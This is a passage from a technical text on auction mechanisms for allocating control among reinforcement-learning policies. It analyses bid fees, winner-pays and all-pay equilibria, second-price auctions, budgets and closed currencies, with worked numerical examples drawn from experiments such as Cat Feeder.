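If bids rise to the cap because nothing in the reward discourages high bids, the simplest fix is to deduct something from an agent's reward whenever it bids. Shabadi and Mallik (2026) do this in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* with a fee proportional to the bid. Their agents bid for control of a single robot or game character, a few steps at a time. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, under certain conditions, a fee gives control to the agent with the most to gain from it, or at least makes that agent the most likely winner. When the fee applies only to the winner, it can also show how much the runner-up would have gained. Their experiments probably didn't meet these conditions, but the agents still performed well.

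### Several goals and one robot

In Shabadi and Mallik's main environment, Cat Feeder, a robot moves around a 30 × 30 grid delivering food to wandering cats. A cat disappears if the robot doesn't reach it within 200 steps. Each cat has its own policy, which earns reward only for that cat, instead of the usual single policy trained to look after all the cats. When a new cat turns up, the system adds another copy of the same policy without retraining.

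Every five steps, each policy submits a bid along with the move it would make. The highest bidder steers the robot for the next five steps, and a random draw breaks ties. The policies can see where all the cats are and how long each has left, so they can learn to judge the competition.

How much a policy gains by winning changes from moment to moment. A cat with 150 steps left loses little if the robot goes elsewhere first, but a cat with five steps left may lose its only chance of a meal. Shabadi and Mallik call the difference the control gain:

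$$G_i = V_i^{\text{win}} - V_i^{\text{lose}}.$$

Here $V_i^{\text{win}}$ is the most reward policy $i$ can expect over the rest of the episode if it controls the next five steps, and $V_i^{\text{lose}}$ is what it can expect if another policy controls them. If the other policies would steer in different directions, the formula uses the direction that is worst for policy $i$.

For example, a policy might expect 40 if it wins, 38 if the policy for a neighbouring cat wins, and 30 if the policy for a cat across the room wins. Its control gain is 40 − 30 = 10. But if the neighbour's policy is its only serious rival, it has only 2 at stake, so the definition can overstate how much a policy has to lose. The control gain is low when all the cats are crowded into one corner, because every rival then steers the same way.

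The control gain corresponds to a buyer's value in the market with four buyers. But the designer doesn't choose it and usually doesn't know it. It depends on how the policies will behave in later auctions and on the fees they will pay there.

### Who pays the fee

The designer sets a bid cap $\beta$, the highest permitted bid, and a fee rate $\rho$, the reward deducted per unit of bid. At a fee rate of 0.5, a bid of 12 costs 6. Shabadi and Mallik analyse two rules. Under winner-pays, only the policy that gets control pays the fee on its bid. Under all-pay, every policy pays, whether it wins or loses. If policy $i$ bids $b_i$ and wins with probability $p_i$, then its expected payoff, compared with losing and paying nothing, is

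$$p_i\,(G_i - \rho b_i) \quad \text{under winner-pays, and} \quad p_i\,G_i - \rho b_i \quad \text{under all-pay.}$$

The winner-pays formula describes a first-price auction, except that nobody receives the payment. Shabadi and Mallik subtract the fee from the reward during training and leave it out when they score the finished system.

Other designs pass the money to another agent. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents also bid for control, but the winner pays its bid to the agent that held control before it. An agent can therefore profit by leaving things in a state that later agents will pay to take over. A fee that no agent receives can't reward such preparation, but it also gives no agent a reason to create a need and then collect payment for it, as the battery owners did when they overloaded their local power line.

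### When only the winner pays

Shabadi and Mallik's first theorem covers winner-pays auctions with whole-number bids. It applies when the highest possible fee, $\rho\beta$, exceeds every policy's control gain and the largest control gain exceeds all the others by more than $\rho$. The policy with the largest gain then wins in any pure equilibrium, which is a set of fixed bids where no policy can do better by changing only its own bid.

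The proof supposes that, in equilibrium, a policy other than the one with the largest gain wins. The winner won't pay more than its own gain, so its bid must be below the cap, which leaves room for a bid one step higher. The policy with the largest gain could make that bid and still come out ahead, because its advantage is worth more than one step of the fee. It would therefore outbid the winner, so the supposed outcome is not an equilibrium.

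Suppose policies A, B and C have control gains of 10, 6 and 2, the fee rate is 0.5 and the cap is 24. Both conditions hold, because the highest possible fee is 12, which is more than 10, and A's advantage over B is 4, which is more than 0.5.

In one equilibrium, A bids 12 and B bids 11. A pays a fee of 6 and keeps 4 of its gain. If A bid 11, it would tie with B and keep only 2.25 on average. If B raised its bid to 12, it would win half the time but pay what control was worth to it, so it would gain nothing by changing.

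In this equilibrium, A's fee of 6 equals B's control gain, so it measures what control of the robot is worth to the next user, as the highest losing bid did when four buyers bid for one unit. The fee would still be 6 if A's gain were 100. If the robot had already fed B's cat, the next user would be C, and A could win with a bid of 4 and a fee of 2.

A's bid isn't truthful in Vickrey's sense, although Shabadi and Mallik describe the fee as a way to get truthful bids. A would break even at a bid of 20 but bids 12, because any more would be wasted. The fee discourages exaggeration, but it also gives the winner a reason to bid no more than it needs to win.

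Other equilibria give a misleading charge. B pays nothing when it loses, so it can safely bid 18 as long as A bids 19, and A then pays 9.5. This example has an equilibrium for every winning bid from 12 to 19. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) excludes such cases by assuming that every bidder bids less than the item is worth to it, since a higher bid can't bring a profit. Under that assumption, A has to bid 12 and B has to bid 11.

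The first theorem also has a small gap, because the published proof doesn't deal with ties. If A's gain were 6.8 and B's were 6.2, the advantage of 0.6 would satisfy the second condition. But both policies could settle on a bid of 12, which costs 6. A would then win half the time and average 0.4, while bidding 13 would win every time but earn 0.3. An advantage of more than twice the fee rate rules this out.

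Learning agents may not find the equilibrium. Deng and colleagues studied repeated first-price auctions in which each bidder's value is a fixed whole number. Their results apply to a broad family of learning methods that seldom repeat bids that have done poorly on average. If three or more bidders share the highest value, their bids settle one step below it. If one bidder values the item most, as A does, the bids may never settle.

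In their example, the bidders have values of 10, 7 and 7 and always choose the bid with the best record so far. The first bidder bids 7 in every round. In two rounds out of three, one of the others bids 6 and the remaining one bids 1. In the third, both bid 1, so the first bidder pays far more than it needs to. The price stays at 7, the item's value to the other two bidders, while the highest losing bid keeps dropping to 1. An observer would therefore learn more from the winner's payment than from the losing bids. Deng and colleagues also cite Kolumbus and Nisan, who proved in 2022 that if two such learners settle, the one with the higher value bids close to the other's value.

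These results are encouraging for winner-pays fees, but they assume values that never change. In Cat Feeder the control gains shift every five steps.

### When every bidder pays

Under all-pay, no set of fixed bids can last if the cap is high enough. Suppose A bids 12 in the same example. B can't profit by bidding higher, so it drops to zero and saves its fee. A then needs only a tiny bid to win, so it lowers its bid. But B can now win cheaply by bidding slightly more, and the two bid each other up again. So in equilibrium, A and B have to choose their bids at random.

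The second theorem describes that equilibrium for at least three policies, where one has the largest gain, another has the second largest, and the rest have less. It allows fractional bids and relies on a result by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. The policy with the largest gain wins with probability

$$1 - \frac{G_2}{2G_1},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two largest gains. In the example, this comes to $1 - 6/20 = 0.7$.

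The 0.7 follows from how the agents bid. A picks a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 12. B bids zero 40% of the time and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way. C always bids zero. A wins whenever B bids zero and half of the remaining 60% of the time, which makes 70%. A's average fee is 3, so its expected profit is $0.7 \times 10 - 3 = 4$, the same as under winner-pays. B's average fee is 1.8, which equals its expected winnings, so its expected profit is zero.

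A single all-pay charge is a much weaker signal than a winner-pays charge. A's fee can be anything from 0 to 6, so a fee of 1 shows only that B's gain was at least 1. If the same situation came up many times, an observer could double A's average fee to get B's gain of 6, but situations in a moving environment rarely repeat exactly.

A tie for second place makes the prediction less definite. Baye and colleagues show that if C's gain were also 6, there would be a continuum of equilibria, differing in how actively B and C compete. By their formulas, A's chance of winning would lie between 0.66 and 0.70, and the total fees would average between 4.64 and 4.80. Even someone who knew the gains exactly could predict the average total only to within that small range.

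Learning is also harder under this rule. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested a standard learning method on several auctions with two bidders whose values were fixed and known. The method settled in first-price auctions but not in all-pay auctions, because methods of this kind can settle only where each bidder has a single best bid. It did learn all-pay bidding when each bidder knew only its own value. The figure of 0.7 therefore describes equilibrium, which training may not reach.

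### A fee too small for the gains

Both theorems depend on the fee being large enough to make somebody stop bidding. Suppose the fee rate in the example falls to 0.1 while the cap stays at 24, so the highest possible fee is 2.4. B gains 6 from control, so it profits even when it bids the cap, and so does A. Both bid 24, and a coin toss decides which one steers the robot. C stays out because control is worth less than 2.4 to it.

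The table shows the winner-pays outcome at several fee rates, using Deng and colleagues' assumption about losing bids.

| Fee rate | Highest possible fee | Policies bidding the cap | Winning bid | Fee paid | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, B and C | 24 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | A, B and C | 24 | 1.2 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | A and B | 24 | 2.4 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | None | 20 | 6 | 1 |
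| 0.5 | 12 | None | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 18 | None | 8 | 6 | 1 |

In the top row, bidding is free, so bids are cheap talk. In the next two rows, bidding carries a fee, but the fee is too small to make B drop out and would be the same if B's gain were 60. At fee rates of 0.3 and above, the winning bid falls as the rate rises, while the fee stays at 6. An observer therefore has to look at the fee rather than the bid, and can't compare bids from systems with different fee rates.

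A designer should therefore choose the fee rate and cap together, so that their product exceeds the gains at stake. Strictly, the product only needs to exceed the second-largest gain, which is why a fee rate of 0.3 works even though the product, 7.2, is less than A's gain of 10. But the designer rarely knows which policy will come second, so the theorem's stronger condition is safer.

The all-pay rule also needs a high enough bid cap. Shabadi and Mallik state their second theorem without mentioning the cap, and the auction that Baye and colleagues analysed has none. In the example, the random bids run up to a fee of 6, so the cap must allow at least that much. At a fee rate of 0.1, A and B again both bid 24, and they average profits of 2.6 and 0.6 even after paying for the auctions they lose. This is an equilibrium with fixed bids, which the theorem rules out.

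A fee can also be too large. Suppose the three gains are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the fee rate is 0.7. The fee on the smallest bid above zero is 0.7, so A would keep 0.3 if it won with that bid. If all three policies bid zero, A wins the tie one time in three and averages 0.33. A is better off bidding zero, and so are the others, which makes control random again.

### Scores in three environments

Shabadi and Mallik also tested their method on two Atari games, Assault and Air-raid, in which the player shoots at enemy ships. They gave each ship its own policy. All the policies in an environment shared one neural network, which they trained with PPO.

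The baselines were a single PPO policy that handled every goal, and Deep W-learning, which also has a separate policy for each goal. Deep W-learning assigns control using a network's estimate of how urgent each policy's situation is. These estimates aren't bids, and the policies aren't charged for them. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The Cat Feeder score is the number of cats fed minus the number that disappeared.

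| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-pays | 49.4 (4.2) | 556 (29) | 3,903 (90) |
| All-pay | 72.5 (4.2) | 577 (43) | 3,870 (77) |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 (2.4) | 311 (160) | 2,438 (626) |
| Single policy | −14.2 (41.9), best of three versions | 359 (26) | 3,549 (1,170) |

The auctions did best in all three environments, by a very wide margin in Cat Feeder. But the separate policies, rather than the fee, may explain much of this advantage. A policy with one cat to feed gets a clear reward for moving closer to it. With a single policy, the designer has to guess which cat the robot should approach. Shabadi and Mallik tried rewarding it for approaching the nearest cat and the one with the least time left, and in both cases more cats disappeared than got fed.

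An experiment in Cat Feeder isolated the effect of the fee by testing rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With no fee, all the policies overbid and performance suffered, while too large a fee discouraged bidding. This is the study's best evidence that the fee itself matters, and the results at both extremes agree with the arithmetic above.

Bidding differed between the environments. In Assault, most bids were zero. Shabadi and Mallik explain that enemy ships there don't expire, so a policy loses little by waiting and random control is good enough. In Air-raid, policies chose the highest bid more often than the other bids, because new ships keep arriving and each policy misses points when it isn't in control. In Cat Feeder, bids covered the full range from 0 to 6. They were mostly low under all-pay and spread more evenly under winner-pays.

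The bids in Air-raid appear saturated, but the auctions still scored well there. When several ships are about equally worth shooting, choosing randomly between their policies loses few points.

### Cat Feeder's own fee

Shabadi and Mallik published their settings, so readers can check them against the theorem. The Cat Feeder policies could bid up to 6 at a fee rate of 0.1, for a maximum fee of 0.6. A policy received 50 when the robot reached its cat and lost 50 if the cat disappeared.

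The fee buys five steps of control, which don't usually decide whether a cat gets fed, so 0.6 shouldn't be compared directly with 50. If the robot covers one tile per step, it needs about 20 steps to travel between two random points on the grid. If a cat has most of its 200 steps left, its policy can easily let another go first, and its control gain may be close to zero.

The gain is much larger when time is short. If the next five steps decide whether the robot reaches a cat, winning is worth about 100 more than losing, counting both the reward and the avoided penalty. The policies also receive a small reward for getting closer to their cats, with a scale of 0.6. If that means 0.6 per tile, five steps in the right direction earn 3, which is five times the highest possible fee.

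So the first theorem's condition almost certainly fails in the auctions that matter most. If two cats are about to disappear on opposite sides of the robot, both policies should bid the cap of 6, and the winner will be chosen at random even if one policy has far more to lose. At a fee rate of 0.1, the highest possible fee is 0.6. To cover a gain of 100, the cap would have to be above 1,000 at that rate. With the cap at 6, the rate would have to be above 16.7, but Shabadi and Mallik's definition keeps it below 1. The highest fee in Assault is also 0.6 (a cap of 2 and a rate of 0.3), while the reward for each ship destroyed is 10.

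Two of the findings suggest that such emergencies are uncommon and that most auctions have little at stake. If gains were usually far above 0.6, most Cat Feeder bids would have been at the cap, and they weren't. If gains were usually far above 6, a fee rate of 1 would hardly have discouraged bidding. The spread of bids may also come partly from the training method's bonus for varied behaviour. Neighbouring bids differ in cost by only 0.1, so even a weak bonus could keep the policies from settling on a single bid.

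The low cap on fees might also explain why all-pay did so much better than winner-pays in Cat Feeder, although the theorems suggest the reverse. Suppose eight policies have gains of 10, 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the cap is 0.6. Under winner-pays, every policy profits from winning even at the cap, so all eight bid 0.6, and the policy with the largest gain wins one time in eight.

Under all-pay, a policy pays its bid of 0.6 even if it loses the draw. If three policies bid the cap, the third expects to gain $2/3 \approx 0.67$ before paying, slightly more than its bid. A fourth would expect only $1.5/4 \approx 0.38$, so it bids zero. The policy with the largest gain now wins one time in three. Even when the cap is too low to separate the bidders, all-pay still screens out those with little to gain. This fits the mostly low all-pay bids that Shabadi and Mallik observed, though they didn't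 test the explanation.

They also prove a more specific result for a simplified world in which goals stay still and the robot moves without error. If one goal will miss its deadline unless it gets the next turn, and every other goal can safely wait, the urgent goal has the largest control gain. Winner-pays then gives that goal control in any pure equilibrium, provided the fee rate is suitable and there is enough room below the cap. Least slack time first, a well-known scheduling rule, would make the same choice. The proof assumes that the penalty for a missed deadline is larger than any reward. In Cat Feeder the two are equal and the cats move, so the result shows how the auction is meant to work but does not guarantee that it will work that way there.

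Even when the policy with the largest gain wins, the outcome may not be the best overall. Two cats sitting together might each have a gain of 6 while a cat on the other side has a gain of 10. Feeding the pair is worth 12 in total, but neither of their policies is rewarded for bidding on the other's behalf. This is why Shabadi and Mallik call the auction a greedy approximation.

### What the charges would show about scarcity

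All of these tests measured performance. Shabadi and Mallik were aiming for good control, not informative prices. They report how often policies made each bid, but not whether the fees rose when the robot's time became scarcer.

One of their experiments could be extended to find out. They trained the system with eight cats and tested it with up to 14, adding a copy of the policy for each extra cat, and the policies still performed well. The robot's time must have been scarcer with 14 cats than with eight, so a tester could record the winning fees at each number of cats and compare them with the second-largest control gain. This would vary only demand, so testing supply would also require a faster robot, or a second one, with the number of cats unchanged.

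With Cat Feeder's settings, the fees can take only seven values, from 0 to 0.6, so all gains above 0.6 look the same. The fees might distinguish a quiet moment from a busy one, but not a busy moment from an emergency.

Good control also seems to need fewer bid levels than an informative price does. When Shabadi and Mallik varied the cap, they found that policies needed at least two bid levels to compete effectively, but that a small number was enough. A few levels can separate the policies that need control now from those that can wait. But a winning fee with only four possible values carries at most 2 bits of information, however many degrees of scarcity there are. A designer who tunes the bidding only for performance may therefore get a fee that carries very little information about scarcity.

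### Setting a fee when nobody knows the gains

A cautious designer can work out the largest possible gain from the rewards, then choose a fee rate and cap whose product exceeds that gain. This guarantees that the cap never binds. In Cat Feeder, the largest possible gain is a little over 100, counting the reward for getting closer.

This makes the fee coarse when there are few bid levels. If six steps have to cover a range of 100, each step adds about 17 to the fee, and the policies will bid zero whether the gain is 3 or 10. Most auctions in Cat Feeder probably involve gains of that size, so a fee that is safe in emergencies could make the outcomes of ordinary auctions random. More levels would solve this in theory, but they would also give the policies more bids to explore and make the differences between neighbouring bids harder to learn.

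Uneven steps might be a better compromise. The winner-pays argument requires the fee to rise with the bid, but not in equal steps. Six levels with fees of 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6, 51.2 and 102.4 would cover the whole range and still separate small gains from moderate ones. Shabadi and Mallik tested only fees proportional to the bid, so it isn't clear how well policies would learn such a scale.

In a simulation, the designer can estimate the gains directly. After some training, the designer saves the environment at many different moments and makes several copies of each. A given policy controls the next five steps in one copy, and a rival controls them in each of the others. The policy's control gain is the difference between what it goes on to earn when it has control and when a rival does, averaged over enough repetitions. The highest fee has to exceed the second-largest gain at a given moment,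 so a designer might set it above, say, 99% of these second-largest gains.

The remaining 1% would be the most serious conflicts, in which two policies both have a great deal to lose and a coin toss does the most damage. Whether to leave them uncovered depends on how harmful a mistake would be. It may not matter much for a robot feeding simulated cats. If the policies stood for patients waiting for an ambulance, the range should cover every case, even if that makes the bids coarser.

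These estimates go out of date because a new fee rate changes the gains it was meant to fit. The control gain includes expected future fees and depends on how well the policies use the control they win. After changing the rate, the designer would have to retrain the policies and measure again, perhaps several times. The gain also depends on the length of each turn, since more is usually at stake in 15 steps than in five. If all the rewards double, the fee rate has to double too, or the fee on a given bid will deter only half as much.

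Outside a simulation, the designer may have only the bids to go on. Many bids at the cap suggest that the highest fee is too low, and many at zero suggest that the fee for the smallest bid increment is too high. But neither sign is conclusive. Assault's policies mostly bid zero because they had little to compete for, and lowering the fee wouldn't have changed that. Changing the fee rate slightly helps to distinguish these cases. If the cap isn't binding and the increments are fine enough, raising the rate by a tenth should lower the winning bids by about a tenth and leave the fees charged almost unchanged. If the bids stay at the cap and the fees rise by a tenth, the highest fee is still too low for the bids to reflect scarcity.

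## Second prices, budgets and payments for harm to others

A bid fee works only if its rate and cap suit the bidders' gains, which the designer can rarely measure. Other schemes base the cost of a bid on rivals' bids, a limited budget or other agents' losses. In principle these schemes need less tuning, but each has a different weakness when bidders have to learn.

### Paying the runner-up's bid

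In the robot example, policies A, B and C had control gains of 10, 6 and 2. If the winner paid the second-highest bid instead of a fee on its own bid, A could bid its full gain of 10, win and pay 6. The designer would not have to choose a fee rate.

As in Vickrey's auction, A's bid would decide whether A wins but not what A pays, so A would have no reason to bid anything other than its true value. Garrido-Merchán notes that this argument does not depend on how rivals behave, so it also holds while rivals are still learning.

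It assumes that the price is subtracted from the agent's reward, and it covers only one auction. When auctions repeat, an agent that loses now may win at a lower price later, and its bid may change what rivals do next.

### Bidding the gain from winning now

In DMart, the datacentre market in *Bring Your Own Objective*, each switch auctions capacity on its network links once per network round trip, about every 10 microseconds. Because the auctions repeat, the right bid for a data transfer is its expected payoff if it wins the current round minus its expected payoff if it loses, where both payoffs account for the prices it will pay later. This difference is close to the control gain of the robot policies.

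Suppose a transfer needs one more turn, and that turn is worth 12 if it comes before a deadline. The price in each round is equally likely to be 4 or 10, so it averages 7. In the last round, losing leaves the transfer with nothing, so it bids 12. It wins at either price, and its expected profit is 12 − 7 = 5. One round earlier, losing leaves it with an expected profit of 5 from the last round, so it bids only 12 − 5 = 7. It wins if the price is 4 and waits if the price is 10.

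| Rounds left | Bid if prices are 4 or 10 | Bid if prices are 8 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.75 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |

The bid rises as the deadline approaches. It also rises when the agent expects a busier network, although the transfer is the same. Such bids depend on expected scarcity as well as urgency, so wrong expectations could push up prices for a while.

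The proof that such bids are best assumes that an agent's bid doesn't affect later prices. In the paper's example of how an agent could exploit such an effect, a transfer in no hurry overbids early to delay rivals with deadlines. Prices would then fall once the rivals had missed their deadlines and left. DMart makes this harder by showing agents only a network-wide summary of past prices and by billing each transfer once, when it finishes. These measures hide the effect without removing it, and the paper doesn't claim a full defence against coalitions.

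In simulations of 144 machines, DMart missed about half as many deadlines at high load as pFabric, a scheduler that favours short transfers, while short transfers took about as long as before. Over 40 periods of changing demand, prices rose and fell with the load, which is encouraging evidence that second prices can follow scarcity. However, the mix of traffic changed along with the load, and the agents calculated their bids from the price summary instead of finding them by trial and error.

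DMart has run only in simulation. Google charges real teams for priority on Borg, but it bases the quota prices on capacity plans instead of auctions.

### Agents that trade control

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, used second-price auctions to build one decision-maker out of many learning agents. Each agent can take a single action, such as moving left. At every step the agents bid for the right to act. The winner acts, then sells control to the winner of the next auction. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, its profit is

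$$\text{reward from acting} + \text{highest bid in the next auction} - \text{second-highest bid in this one}.$$

If every agent bids the total reward that would follow from its own action, the agent with the best action wins. Chang and colleagues proved that this is an equilibrium, but worse equilibria also exist. Suppose control is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, and they bid 100 and 0. The first agent wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is 0. The second agent could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2 to it, so neither agent has a reason to change its bid.

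The bid of 100 does further damage because the previous agent receives 100 while the buyer pays 0. Someone has to create the missing 100, and the previous agent's inflated income raises bids in earlier auctions. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

Their remedy is to give every agent a copy of itself. An agent that bids too low loses to its copy, and because both copies value control equally, the two highest bids are the same in equilibrium. The seller then receives exactly what the buyer pays.

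Chang and colleagues tested this on a chain of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Without copies, agents learned to bid almost nothing under the two rules that conserved money. Under the rule that didn't conserve money, the agent that moved away from the goal outbid the agent that moved towards it. No group without copies found the best route. The most efficient learners had copies and used a rule under which the buyer paid the seller the second-highest bid.

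Copies also change what the price measures. If the buyer who values a unit at 8 had a copy in the market with four buyers, the price of a single unit would rise from 6 to 8. Chang and colleagues want this effect, because the payment is supposed to reward the previous agent for the full value of the position it created. In a processor market, the copy would not represent real demand, so an operator who trusted the price might pay 7 for a second unit that would add only 6 in value.

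Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that copies also eliminate profit. The winner pays everything control is worth to it, so an independent owner has no reason to enter an agent, let alone copy it.

They also tried the opposite extreme, a simulated translation network with only one agent for each pair of languages. At some steps, only one agent had a use for the text on sale, so the second-highest bid was zero. If the seller still received the highest bid, the market's operator had to make up the difference, which at one step was $0.88 on a task worth $1. If the seller received only what the buyer paid, it couldn't cover its costs and dropped out. The agents before it then had no buyer, and the whole network failed. With several agents per language pair, whose costs differed slightly, the network recovered, although two of the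 four bidding methods did poorly until there were four agents per pair.

The zero price measured scarcity correctly, because no other agent was competing for that step. But the same payment also had to reward the previous agent for its work, and zero was far too low for that.

Gemp and colleagues therefore preferred first-price auctions, in which agents have to learn how far to bid below their values. In a market of agents that gathered information to answer questions, PPO agents succeeded on 40% of tasks, while agents that learned values and bid reductions separately succeeded on 73%. Both were rewarded with profit, so the difference came from how they learned. PPO compared each profit with a running average. As competition grew, even a winning bid earned less than the old average, so PPO made such bids less likely and moved towards lower ones.

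### Losing bidders with nothing to learn from

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the loser's bid, but the loser may have no reason to bid its true value. This explains the average price of about 0.27 in *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, by Kolumbus and Nisan, where the two agents valued the item at 1 and 0.5. The agents used multiplicative weights, a method that makes a bid more likely the more it would have earned in past auctions.

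The stronger agent soon learns to bid above 0.5. The weaker agent then earns zero from every bid up to its value, so its experience gives it no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that the stronger agent's bids end up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, while the weaker agent's stay scattered over the whole range from 0 to 0.5.

This gives the people behind the agents a reason to lie. A user who values the item at 0.4 will lose to a rival who values it at 0.5 if both tell their agents the truth. If the first user claims a value of 1, that user's agent will keep the rival from winning and pay about 0.27 on average. The user gains about 0.13 per auction, and the item goes to the person who values it less.

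*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) showed that the problem extends to other deterministic truthful auctions. The runner-up keeps bidding too low if the winner learns at least as fast. If the runner-up learns faster, it learns to bid its true value in a second-price auction, presumably because it can still win sometimes while it is learning.

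A designer can seldom control who learns faster, so Aggarwal and colleagues propose adding some randomness to the auction. One simple version works as follows. Occasionally, the auctioneer picks a bidder at random, draws a price $r$ between 0 and 1, and sells at that price if the bid is at least as high. A bidder with value $v$ that bids $b$ then earns on average

$$\int_0^b (v-r)\,dr = vb - \frac{b^2}{2},$$

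which is greatest when $b = v$. The agent with a value of 0.5 would average 0.125 by bidding 0.5, 0.105 by bidding 0.3 and nothing by bidding 0. These differences are small, but before there were none at all.

The drawback is that the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder, or to nobody. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a seller does better by starting with a randomised auction and switching to an ordinary second-price auction at a time fixed in advance. Over $T$ auctions, the revenue lost relative to truthful bidding then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $T^{3/4}$ for the best single rule. Over a million auctions, ignoring constants, the loss is about 1,000 instead of 32,000.

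Some markets already contain enough variation. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) shows that learners in second-price auctions learn to bid truthfully if their values are redrawn every round and they start by exploring at random. A processor market with a changing mix of jobs is closer to this case than to one in which the same agent always loses.

Varying supply during training should help too. Suppose the buyers worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 train with one to four units on sale and can't see how many there are. With two units, the buyer worth 6 wins if it outbids the buyer worth 4, so it learns to bid above 4, though not necessarily as much as 6. With three, the buyer worth 4 likewise learns to bid above 2. The price would then lie between 4 and 6 with one unit, between 2 and 4 with two, and between 0 and 2 with three. It might be too low, but it would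 fall as supply grew.

If buyers could see the supply, the buyer that values a unit at 6 might learn a separate bid for auctions with one unit. It would always lose those auctions, so it would again have no reason to bid accurately in them. In a first-price auction, by contrast, agents need to see the supply for the price to respond to it at all.

### Budgets and closed currencies

A budget gives bids a cost because an agent can't spend the same money twice. This works even if the reward leaves out payments, as it did for Alibaba's advertising agents. Let $\mu$ be the extra value an agent could obtain with one more credit. Buying an item of value $v$ at price $p$ is worthwhile if $v$ exceeds $\mu p$, so in a second-price auction the agent should bid

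$$b = \frac{v}{\mu}.$$

If an agent's reward does not subtract payments, it should limit its bid only when the budget binds and $\mu$ is positive. If the agent will have money left over, $\mu$ is zero and no bid is too high. An agent whose reward subtracts payments should bid $v/(1+\mu)$, which equals its true value $v$ when the budget does not bind.

For example, an agent whose reward excludes payments might see four items, worth 12, 8, 4 and 2, each selling for 4 credits.

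| Budget | Items it can buy | Value of another credit | Highest sensible bid for the item worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 12, 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 12 | 12, 8, 4 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 16 | All four | 0 | No limit |

Pacing means multiplying every value by the same factor. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) calls it the dominant practice for bidders with budgets and notes that it falls short of the best result by at most the value of one item. The agent still has to find the right factor, which depends on the prices it will face later.

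Budgets can make prices respond to supply while leaving them at an arbitrary level. If agents with binding budgets spend $M$ credits in total on $m$ cores at a single price, that price is $M/m$. Halving the number of cores doubles the price, but so does handing out twice as many credits, even though cores are no scarcer. Doubling the value of every job leaves the price unchanged, as doubling the apple reward did in the simple model of Fruit Market. An operator could use such a price to compare busy and quiet periods, but not to decide how much to pay for another core.

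A closed currency goes further by making agents earn what they spend. The best-known example is Eric Baum's Hayek machine, a learning program named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces the idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which agents bid to post messages. Jürgen Schmidhuber added a rule that money must be conserved, and Baum enforced property rights more strictly.

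In their general version of the algorithm, no agent can bid more than its wealth. As in *Economy of Minds*, each winner pays its bid to the previous owner of control and keeps any reward from its own action. Suppose three agents complete a task that pays 10 at the end. The first buys control for 2 and sells it to the second for 5, the second sells it to the third for 8, and the third collects the 10. Their profits are 3, 3 and 2, and adding the 2 paid to the original owner gives 10. If the third agent had paid 12 for control, it would have lost 2, and it could repeat the mistake only until its wealth ran out.

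The market removes the agents' power to bid, so they don't need a reward function that discourages overbidding. Baum reports in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that the price comes to estimate future reward, and that new agents can enter only if they can expect to do better than their direct competitors. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later version in which an agent whose wealth exceeds 1,000 can create new agents and take a share of their profits. All agents in that version pay a tax on the computing time they use.

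Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reports that the method learned more complex block-stacking tasks than any earlier learning program. *Economy of Minds* has since extended the design to more general agents that choose actions with a model. But these prices measure the reward still to come from a position, not how many other agents need control.

Bankruptcy also corrects mistakes slowly, because a rich agent's budget doesn't constrain its bids. An agent with a wealth of 1,000 that overpays by 1 in each auction can distort prices for a thousand auctions before it runs out of money.

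### Random traders and a no-loss rule

A stricter rule forbids any trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder (1993) found in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* that this rule was enough for their random traders to achieve close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

That result concerns who gets the goods, and the price can behave quite differently. The table shows the average first rejected bid in the market with four buyers when each buyer makes one random bid. Without a no-loss rule, every bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. With the rule, the upper limit is the buyer's own value.

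| Units on sale | Truthful bids | Random bids, no rule | Random bids, no-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the no-loss rule, the average price is exactly right at every level of supply, although the bids contain no information about values. This is a coincidence that would disappear if the buyers' values doubled. The allocation is poor, because a single unit yields an average value of 5 out of a possible 8. The no-loss rule raises that to 6.9 but cuts the average price by more than half. A supply test based only on average prices would favour the market with the worse allocation, so the test also has to vary the buyers' values.

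Efficiency stays well below 100% here partly because each buyer bids only once. Gode and Sunder's traders could keep drawing new random bids. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed that assumption and found that the no-loss rule was no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning sharply improved efficiency in this setting, although it had slightly reduced it when traders could redraw their bids.

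### Charging for harm to others

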